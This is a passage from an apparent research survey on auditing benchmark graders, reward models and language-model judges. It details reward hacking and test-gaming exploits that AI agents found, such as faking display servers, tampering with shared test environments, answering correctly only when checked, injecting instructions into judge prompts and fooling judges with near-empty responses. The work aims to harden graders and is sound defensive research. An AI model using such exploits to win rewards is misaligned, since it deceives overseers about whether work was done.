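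A patch that passes the tests isn't necessarily an exploit, because it may be the correct fix. In the runs without the excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix itself, compared with 6 of 141 when the attacker could see what to avoid. The attacker labelled one of its supposed exploits a "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. Memorization may also have contributed, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes getting GPT-5.2 to reproduce the reference fix for one of these 49 tasks. Rajan's first version, from June 2026, didn't check whether passing patches were correct and reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) were hackable, including three that had accepted only the correct fix.

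Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The 57.8% rate is most relevant to a developer who can use the reference fix in the search. A policy wouldn't have the fix, so the 32.0% rate is closer to its situation, although a policy also wouldn't see the tests and would get far more than three attempts. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the rates could be quite different for other projects.

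Weak tests might also inflate published scores. Across 134 public submissions, models solved the tasks that the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for tasks the attacker had passed, honestly or not, so the hacked tasks were mostly just easier to pass. Rajan found a modest additional effect of weak tests only after pooling the three attacker runs (p = 0.014).

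Attackers also miss errors that plain mutation finds. The graders in the Terminal-Bench-Science benchmark check scientific results such as fitted parameters and tables. Rajan corrupted the correct results for 40 tasks in 780 ways, such as scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows and inserting missing values, and submitted them. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward when every location in the tables was missing. A coding agent told to find shortcuts had scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five.

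### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also examined patches that had been used as training data. The developers of SWE-smith, a system that generates coding tasks by planting bugs in real projects, released 5,016 agent trajectories (records of an agent's steps) that they had used to train a 32-billion-parameter model. They kept a trajectory only if its patch passed the tests, so the tests were in effect the reward. Rajan took one patch per task from 12 projects and excluded those that matched the reference fix word for word. The comparison gave a result for 873 of the remaining patches.

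| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgement from the issue, both patches and the results of the comparison. It judged that 60 of the 169 differences came from wrong fixes, 91 were harmless and 18 were unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person checked these labels. The rate was 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a sample from a third.

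One wrong fix recognised the random number generator state produced by the test's seeds, then returned answers from a table. Most were less deliberate, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 components and a login service that lost its check for a secure connection. The model trained on all of these fixes as examples of good work.

### Why a different program may still be right

The fall from 530 differing patches to 60 wrong ones is typical. When Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, they judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. A reference solution meets the task's requirements, but it also reflects many choices that the task leaves open, such as the wording of an error message or the order of items in a list, and a program that reflects different choices is just as good. The reference can also be worse. In 15 of the differences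 that Rajan's reviewer called harmless, the patch in the training data followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, try to build this distinction into the search. For each accepted patch, a language-model agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for ones that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch only if

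- it checks something that the task description requires,
- the reference solution passes it, and
- the patch fails it.

The first condition excludes tests that would fail a patch for wording an error message differently, and the second excludes tests that are wrong. A second agent applies the first condition by checking each test against the task description alone.

Requirements that the description only implies are the hardest to judge. If more than half of the models skip such a requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the description and don't count the omission against any patch. They admit that this can excuse real failures, because models may skip something obvious if tests never reward it.

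They applied the method to 4,487 accepted attempts by recent models on five benchmarks, and refuted 34.4% of them:

| Benchmark | Accepted attempts | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The two highest rates are for benchmarks whose developers wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, although the SWE-Marathon rate is based on only two tasks. Longer tasks have more requirements, so there are more that a test suite can fail to check.

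These percentages depend heavily on the method. On the three benchmarks with newly written tests, the full audit refuted 43% of accepted attempts, while an older technique that strengthens the tests before any attempts are examined refuted 8.5%. A reduced version of TestJack, which audits a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest, refuted 63.6%, but the full audit confirmed only half of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, because one test of a doubtful requirement can then reject dozens of attempts.

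In Rajan's audit of DeepSWE, the measured error rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. Of 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, close to TestJack's 43.5%. But two model reviewers agreed that a patch was wrong in only 47 cases, and a stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9%). Rajan describes this as a lower bound, and the reviewer was unsure about another 15. The comparison with TestJack is rough because the two audits used different attempts and different versions of the benchmark, but most of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% probably comes from different standards for calling a patch wrong.

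The estimates for SWE-bench Verified are closer together. TestJack refuted 7.6% of accepted patches. For an earlier generation of tools, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong.

### Tests written to repair a suite

The natural way to fix a grader after finding an exploit is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and first ran each one on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference, so they would have rejected correct work if added to a grader. The mistakes were ordinary, such as importing a module by the wrong path or expecting a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them.

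Rajan also had a language-model judge decide whether each test would block the exploit it targeted. The judge said yes 92 times, and running the tests could settle 61 of those cases:

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reference passes, exploit fails (the judge was right) | 31 |
| Reference fails | 14 |
| Reference and exploit both pass | 16 |

The judge was wrong in 30 of 61 cases. When the pipeline first discarded tests that failed on the reference, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42. In the run without that filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan's code contributed to the confusion, because one script applied whatever parts of a patch would fit, dropped the rest without an error, and then ran the tests.

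Rajan therefore recommends running every new test on both the reference and the exploit, which adds little work. A later version of the pipeline that followed this rule produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Automated loops that alternate between attacking a grader and repairing it need the same safeguard.

### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites reject correct programs at least as often as they accept wrong ones. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so every solution that used another name failed before any test could run. In another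 18.8%, the tests checked functionality beyond what was described. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies to the tasks that were hardest for o3, where faulty tests are bound to be concentrated. Even if every other task were sound, 82 of the 500 tasks would have faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit found both kinds of mistake. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, more than twice the 4.1% that OpenAI's automated review had found.

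Overly strict tests also distort what a policy learns. When tests require a function name that the description doesn't give, only a model that remembers the original project can supply it. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 rely on such memory in a task whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a later release of the software.

Running new tests on the reference solution doesn't detect this kind of strictness. The reference passes the suite that imports `get_annotation` because the reference defines that function. To detect the problem, a tester has to check that the suite accepts several different correct solutions. The solutions whose differences Rajan's reviewers set aside as harmless could serve this purpose, once someone has confirmed that they are correct.

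## What do language models add as searchers for grader mistakes?

To fuzz the grader in an agent environment, a tester has to generate sequences of actions, because the grader checks the results of those actions. Random mutation rarely produces a useful sequence. A language model can read the task, infer what the grader probably checks, and choose actions that target those checks.

One task from SETA, a large collection of command-line exercises for agents, requires a virtual display with three screen resolutions, all of which a standard query tool must list. A legitimate solution installs several packages, writes a configuration file and starts a display server. If a fuzzer changes one character of a command, that command usually fails, and so do the later ones that depend on it. Nearly every mutated sequence of commands therefore ends with no display and a reward of 0, so the fuzzer has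 no partial successes to mutate further. Mutated JSON fails at parsing for much the same reason, and *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) describes this as a general problem with structured inputs.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of exploit that language models found in the display task. Some attackers built empty packages with the right names. Others started a process that only resembled a display server, or replaced the query tool with one that printed the expected lines. Each exploit takes several coordinated actions and a good guess about what the grader reads.

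### Reading code as well as running it

A language model can propose outputs one at a time, or it can write a program that generates them. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that testing with a generator program requires fewer model responses, because one response can produce many inputs. Generator programs suit answer checkers, which run quickly. In agent environments, the model usually acts as the agent and attacks the grader directly.

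If the model can also read the grader's code, it can find faults that running the code does not reveal. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times.

Reading the code can also show that a grader checks something other than what a tester would expect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, which tests agents that work with medical records. Its environment reports to the agent that a change to a record has succeeded, but no code makes the change, and the grader scores the agent's message. A tester who mutated the records would learn nothing about this grader. The benchmark's developers disclosed the simplification in their paper, so whether it is a defect depends on what the score is meant to measure.

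Models can look for wrong rejections in the same way. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model auditor on 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys, in over 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which suggests that many of them rejected correct work or were impossible to complete.

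### How a language model compares with a fuzzer

A fuzzer may run thousands of inputs a second, while a language model may need minutes for one attack on an agent task. The largest audit described below ran just over 20 attacks per task. *FunFuzz* (2026), which tests compilers with programs written by language models, therefore compares fuzzers over both equal time and equal numbers of inputs. Its case for language models rests on the value of each input, because they cannot match a mutational fuzzer's speed. Trading speed for more valuable inputs usually makes sense in slow agent environments, because a fuzzer would spend most of its time restoring the environment between failed tries.

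Language models also tend to repeat themselves. Deng (2023), in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, observed that they write ordinary programs like those in their training data, whereas fuzzing benefits from unusual ones. Deng therefore gave the model examples of programs that had triggered bugs in the past. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) connected reasoning models to the fuzzer AFL++ and measured how often their responses duplicated one another. Random mutation isn't biased toward familiar ideas, but it reaches few of the states that matter here.

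A fuzzer can repeat its whole run if it starts from the same random seed and the program is deterministic, but a language model may find an exploit in one run and miss it in the next. In one experiment described below, Claude Opus 5 attacked each of 102 tasks three times and succeeded at least once on 47.1% of them, but only in 30.1% of all attempts. On the tasks it exploited at least once, it succeeded in about 64% of attempts. A tester can save and replay a successful attack, but learns less about the grader from a failed one than from a fuzzer's exact record of what it tried.

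### BenchJack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automated auditor that drives a coding agent through three stages. First, the agent maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader receives data that a model controls. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional code scanners. Finally, it builds and runs an exploit, aiming for the highest possible score without doing any task.

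The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and an ordinary agent, without modifying the benchmark beforehand. It may rely only on what a model could observe and do during a normal evaluation. These rules exclude cheating by the person who runs the benchmark.

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in a container that the submitted patch can alter |
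| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| The grader executes text from the agent | AgentBench evaluates some answers as Python code |
| The agent's answer can pose as instructions to a judge | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to set it apart |
| String matching is too loose | WebArena accepts some long lists that contain the right answer |
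| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench does not count some scoring errors as failures |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file in the agent's workspace |
| The agent has needless permissions | AgentBench gives one of its containers control over the host's other containers |

Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, where it found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and a few of the benchmark-wide flaws caused most of the damage. The two most common routes were a shared environment and trust in results that the agent could have written. Fuzzing an individual task's tests would be an indirect way to find either.

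After one round of patches, the original exploits almost always stopped working. But when Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. Most of the others had weak isolation, such as an agent and grader running in the same process, which patches to the code did not fix.

Three rounds of attack and repair on those four benchmarks reduced the exploitable share to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The sample is favourable because Wang, Li and colleagues chose the benchmarks that had responded best to the first patch. The measure also does not count wrong rejections.

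### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues began by auditing 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass each task without doing the work, and could not read the grader's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published the data and sorted the 3,632 successful attacks into overlapping categories. In 2,243 attacks, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, it made up the expected output.

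The count of exploitable tasks is less certain than the count of attacks. A later study by an overlapping team reports the same 3,632 attacks but 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. Its count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 47 of 89 tasks, up from 13. BenchJack exploited almost all 89 because it could read the benchmark's code and attack the tasks' shared environment.

The hacker-fixer loop uses three language-model agents to harden a grader:

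1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and sees summaries of those that failed.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and changes the grader to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the changed grader accepts its work, the loop keeps the change. If not, the loop discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

Each repair blocks one exploit, so the hacker has to find another. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the hardened graders with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hacker could read the grader's code during hardening, but the stronger attacker could not. Fixers working on different tasks could also share repairs to common code.

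They tested the method on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and on KernelBench, where a model writes a program for a graphics processor and earns more reward the faster the program runs. The figures for published exploits come from attackers that were given a description of a published exploit.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
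|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack based on a published exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attack without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempt | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench grader needed another repair after the loop finished. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution in place of a solver. The fixers blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution didn't load code this way, so it kept passing, but the final grader rejected every honest program from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Zhong and colleagues then had a fixer relax the rules that were too strict.

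An earlier version of the same grader shows why the attack success rate isn't enough on its own. After five iterations, it stopped every attack that Gemini made without hints, but it also rejected all of Gemini's honest programs. Once relaxed, it accepted 98% of the honest programs and 61% of the attacks. From the eighth iteration on, the relaxed grader also blocked all the attacks.

Zhong and colleagues generated the KernelBench attacks once, for a single task, and rescored them against each version of the grader, which all the tasks share. They argue that new attacks would have looked the same, because the attacker could see neither the grader nor its verdicts. A policy in training receives the grader's verdicts as rewards, so it can adapt to a new version.

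Even with a real solver, the Terminal-Bench graders' acceptance rate for honest work fell by 11 percentage points after hardening. In one task, the agent has to debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients with a reference, which blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the formula being optimised. Another task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, this leaves the same visible state as an ordinary deletion, so changing only the grader cannot make it distinguish the two.

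### Separating the grader from the workspace

In the successor study, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) changed the environment before attacking it. Their system runs the reference solution in a disposable container and compares the files before and after to list those that count as the task's output. When an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container, where the grader runs. The agent can therefore no longer interfere with the grader by leaving a background process running or by replacing a program the grader uses, unless that program is on the list.

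The initial list is generous and often includes the agent's whole working folder. The attack and repair rounds that follow can shorten it as well as change the grader. A repair has to pass three checks:

- a reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter the task,
- the new grader must accept a stored collection of correct solutions, and
- a solver that has seen neither the grader nor a reference solution must complete the task.

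For one image-classification task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver's program needed a file that the shortened file list left out. The fixer put the file back and kept its other defences. The graders accepted 91.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts with the three checks, but only 71.2% without them.

The small model GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the hardening on Terminal-Bench, for an estimated average of $1.45 per task. Zeng and colleagues then had three stronger models attack 102 tasks, three times each, at three levels of knowledge. The attacker received either no hints, descriptions of eight published exploits, or the grader's current code with the list of output files. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of all attempts:

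| State of the environment | Honest work accepted | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The original rates are high partly because Zeng and colleagues selected tasks that Luna could exploit, so the changes between rows are more informative. Separation more than halved the success rate of attacks without hints, but barely affected an attacker who could read the grader. Most of the progress against that attacker came from the repairs, which brought its success rate down to 76.8% after two rounds. The remaining 13 rounds lowered it by another 13.7 points.

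After the grader was separated from the agent, attackers given the published exploits did worse than attackers given no hints. Most of those exploits tamper with programs that the agent and grader used to share, so the hints described attacks that no longer worked. A developer who tests a hardened grader only against known exploits could therefore overestimate its security, because the test would mostly show that outdated attacks fail.

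On KernelBench, knowledge of the grader made an even larger difference. After hardening, Opus 5's attacks never succeeded when it couldn't see the grader's code, with or without hints, but 81.1% succeeded when it could. Attacker strength also matters, as in Rajan's audit, but this comparison used the same model and changed only the information it had. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew.

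The rates without the code better reflect what a policy can do in training, although the policy may have seen a public benchmark's code in its training data. Reading the code also makes a searcher more useful to the defender. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the hacker during hardening, Opus 5's final success rate with the code was 91.2%, compared with 63.1% when the hacker could read it.

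KernelBench calculates a program's speedup by dividing the reference program's time by the submitted program's time, so slowing the reference raises the score. In the June study, Gemini 3.1 Pro never exploited this in 49 attacks on one task without access to the grader. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash exploited it twice when it could read the grader's code.

### When the search stops

In the successor study, the loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row against the current grader. It can stop early only if it has also accepted at least one repair and no previous attack on the current version has earned the reward. The system then labels the task "robust". The label means that one model failed within a small budget. Even after three failures, that model could still have a fairly high chance of succeeding on the next try.

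Such a search missed an exploit in one KernelBench task, which asks for a program that averages a large array of numbers. The hacker first tampered with the reference results and code, and the fixer protected them. The hacker then wrote a program that returned correct answers when the grader checked them and empty ones when it measured the time. When the fixer made the grader check the timed answers too, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied a new input for each run. Three more attacks failed and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found another exploit, which did the work on the CPU while the grader timed only the GPU.

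Zhong and colleagues argue that such gaps matter less when the hacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, because both will tend to propose the same exploits. This is reasonable for a short training run, but over a long one the policy may find by chance an exploit that neither model would have proposed, and the reward will then reinforce it.

### The judge that decides what counts as an exploit

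An attacker that earns the reward may have done the task honestly. In the data that Bercovich and colleagues released, Claude Opus 4.6 earned the reward in 2,146 attempts under instructions to cheat, and a language-model judge classified 1,027 of them as honest solutions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge classified 38 of 1,533 rewarded attempts as honest. Without a judge, the audit would have greatly overstated how often Opus exploited the graders.

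The judge's mistakes also affect the results. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 environments in which the judge had reported an exploit and found no false alarms. This check does not measure how often the judge missed an exploit. When only attacks confirmed by the judge are counted, the success rate without hints on Terminal-Bench falls from 39.2% to 31.5% before hardening and from 16.7% to 12.7% after it. The choice of count therefore changes the rates, but hardening cuts them by more than half either way.

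Judges do worse on some related tasks. Rajan cites an experiment in which a language model identified malicious patches on SWE-bench Verified with only 55.4% accuracy. Bercovich and colleagues tested how much a judge relies on what the attacker writes about its own actions. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest attempts, the judge caught 82% of exploits when it saw the full record, but only 44% when it saw just the actions and their results. Since a judge had also supplied most of the original labels, these figures partly measure agreement between judges.

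Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge every attack in their evaluation, including its own. During hardening, the judge saw only a summary of the attack and the end of the grader's log. The attackers in these experiments had no particular reason to hide what they were doing, but training a policy against such a judge might give the policy a reason to.

Some cases are hard to classify because the task is vague. In one task, an agent was supposed to repair shell scripts so that they run in a simpler command interpreter. It instead added a line that restarts each script in the original interpreter. The audit counts this as an exploit, though a user who only needs the scripts to run might accept it.

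A tester can avoid the judge by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) builds them into text-based games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for 89 terminal tasks, using hidden solutions and readable tests. A developer could use planted exploits to measure how often a searcher finds a known weakness before relying on that searcher to look for unknown ones. The detector registers only the planted exploits, so it misses any others that an agent finds.

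## Can reward models and language-model judges be fuzzed?

A fuzzer can send responses to a reward model or a language-model judge as easily as to an answer checker, but the runs give it much less information. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and its code has few branches. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input usually executed 100% of a network's code. A coverage-guided fuzzer would therefore discard almost everything after its first seed.

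A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response, because it normally samples its output randomly. Suppose it accepts a certain wrong response 20% of the time. A tester who submits the response once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and one who submits it ten times still has about an 11% chance. A policy may write similar responses thousands of times during training and will receive the reward for about a fifth of them. Tests of a judge should therefore compare acceptance rates over repeated runs, unless the developer has switched off the randomness.

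Finally, a network's errors aren't confined to a few faulty lines of code. *DeepXplore* and its successors looked for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misjudge them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that these examples are spread throughout the input space, however finely a coverage measure divides it.

### Neuron coverage

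Pei and colleagues proposed counting active neurons instead of executed lines. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from its inputs, and it counts as covered if that number exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons.

If four of a network's six neurons exceed a threshold of 0 but only one exceeds 0.75, neuron coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. Single inputs that executed all of the code covered less than 10% of the neurons, so a search still had many neurons left to cover.

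DeepXplore changes ordinary inputs to both activate new neurons and make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One self-driving model steered correctly on a photograph of a bend but steered into the guardrail when the photograph was slightly darker. *TensorFuzz* (2018) then adapted the whole coverage-guided fuzzing loop to neural networks.

Because DeepXplore searched for disagreement as well as coverage, its results don't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria* argues that the search for adversarial examples was probably responsible for the results. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by adding a coverage objective to two standard attacks on image and driving models. They generated 2,095 test suites and compared coverage with the number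 of errors found. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also found that coverage-guided search exposed fewer failures than a search that followed the network's gradients.

The evidence for language models is more recent and no more encouraging. Ren, Song and colleagues (*Antidote or Placebo?*, 2026) took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered versions of each. In one version, small edits changed the model's prediction; in the other, similar edits did not. The two sets differed by only 0.32% in the coverage they added, although the first should have added much more if coverage tracked errors. Some coverage measures could not increase because the original texts already activated virtually every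 neuron in BERT, an older language model, at the lowest threshold. Using coverage to guide the search produced only about 3–5% more errors.

Neuron coverage did usually rise with the variety of the texts, so a tester could use it to notice when a test set lacks variety. Ren and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers and text generators, not graders, but reward models and judges use the same kind of network, and nobody has shown that coverage works better on them.

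### Rewrites that should not change the verdict

Metamorphic tests, which compare verdicts on related inputs, need no access to the network's internals. They are harder to apply to a reward model because it returns a number, and a small change in that number may be justified. For example, putting a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score may be correct.

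Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, avoid this problem by rewriting two responses in the same way and checking only which one scores higher. Let R be the reward model, x a prompt, and y₁ and y₂ a better and a worse response. If x′, y₁′ and y₂′ are the rewritten versions, the property is

R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) exactly when R(x′, y₁′) > R(x′, y₂′).

The quotation marks should now lower both responses' scores by about the same amount. This also suits training methods that compare responses within a group, since they depend more on the ranking than on the absolute scores.

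Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of rewrite to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and evaluated ten leading models. The rewrites included paraphrasing, introducing typing errors, adding meaningless text, putting spaces around punctuation marks and renaming the variables in a program. Every model lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance on the more adversarial rewrites.

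One rewrite exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In its maths pairs, the correct solution always had its answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently been relying partly on the box, which a policy can easily learn to write.

### Near-empty responses

The rule that an empty output should earn nothing is also a useful test of judges. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed a judge failing this test when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (pieces of words) and consisted of stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge accepted them even though it had been given the reference answer.

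They then submitted ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. These are the acceptance rates on a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier, trained as a grader | 4.6% | 26.7% |
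| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |

The rates vary a lot between datasets. General-Verifier accepted a blank space 26.7% of the time here and 66.8% of the time on a set of competition maths problems. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably lower the rates and sometimes raised them. Removing the question from the judge's instructions, so that it only compared the response with the reference answer, lowered them substantially.

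All of these judges are now old, and at least some newer ones do better. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of degenerate response in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, was vulnerable to essentially one kind.

Lyu and colleagues also predicted which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that makes up 1% of responses and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. One that makes up 4% and passes 40% of the time earns about 4.1, so the policy should exploit it first.

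To test this, they fine-tuned a small policy to produce each pattern at a controlled rate and trained it against the judges. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest predicted number of rewards came first in all 12, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only 6.

Without that preparation, the policy almost never wrote such responses (19 times in 174,760), and three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A fuzzer's list of accepted responses should therefore include an estimate of how often the policy writes each one.

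### Using the score to guide the search

Like partial credit, a reward model's score lets a search detect small improvements. But a high score isn't evidence of a mistake, since the response may be good. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model as the oracle, which turns the search into a differential test.

They used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the searcher. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second one, the searcher's own reward is

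R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ exceeds a threshold.

The threshold was the average score of an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, and the searcher received much less reward for responses that scored below it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the searcher received the most reward for responses that the second model scored very low.

Bukharin and colleagues paired each response with an ordinary one. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the searcher's response and human annotators preferred the ordinary one. They compared the method with replacing words by synonyms and with training a policy on R₁ alone for much longer than usual:

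| Reward model | Synonyms | R₁ alone | R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others, so a developer can't rely on a list of exploits from someone else's reward model.

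Training on R₁ alone found few errors because the resulting responses were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The second model mainly pushed the search toward responses that were actually bad. In a simulation that used a third reward model in place of human judgement, giving the two scores equal weight reduced the success rate from 93% to 16%.

In the simulation, the gap between the two reward models' scores had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05). On the searcher's responses, where the gaps were much larger, the correlation was −0.70. This supports investigating the largest gaps first, though a flaw that both models share produces no gap.

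Confirming the attacks was also a problem. Bukharin and colleagues also asked language-model judges to compare the responses, and counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, the human annotators confirmed 83%, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Responses designed to fool one learned grader may also fool the judge that checks the result.

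### A weakness that training found in Gaia2

The grader in *Gaia2* compares each action that changes the environment with a reference action. Exact rules check fields such as which email is being answered, and a language model checks free text. An agent learned to get wrong work accepted by filling its actions with code, which shows how a judge can be the weak part of a mostly rule-based system.

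The exploit appeared in search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. In these tasks, the only action that counts in a correct solution is the final message to the user, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the language model. The style check that the developers added stopped this exploit in follow-up experiments, where they saw no further reward hacking.

The developers acknowledge that their tests with altered reference actions "only catch anticipated behaviors". They also compared the grader with human labels on 450 agent runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. The figure was only 53% when a language model judged each whole run by itself using the same criteria. Dividing the work between exact rules and narrow questions for a judge therefore helps. But all 450 runs were honest attempts, so the 99% is weak evidence that the grader resists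 exploits.

### Exploitation measured against an exact oracle

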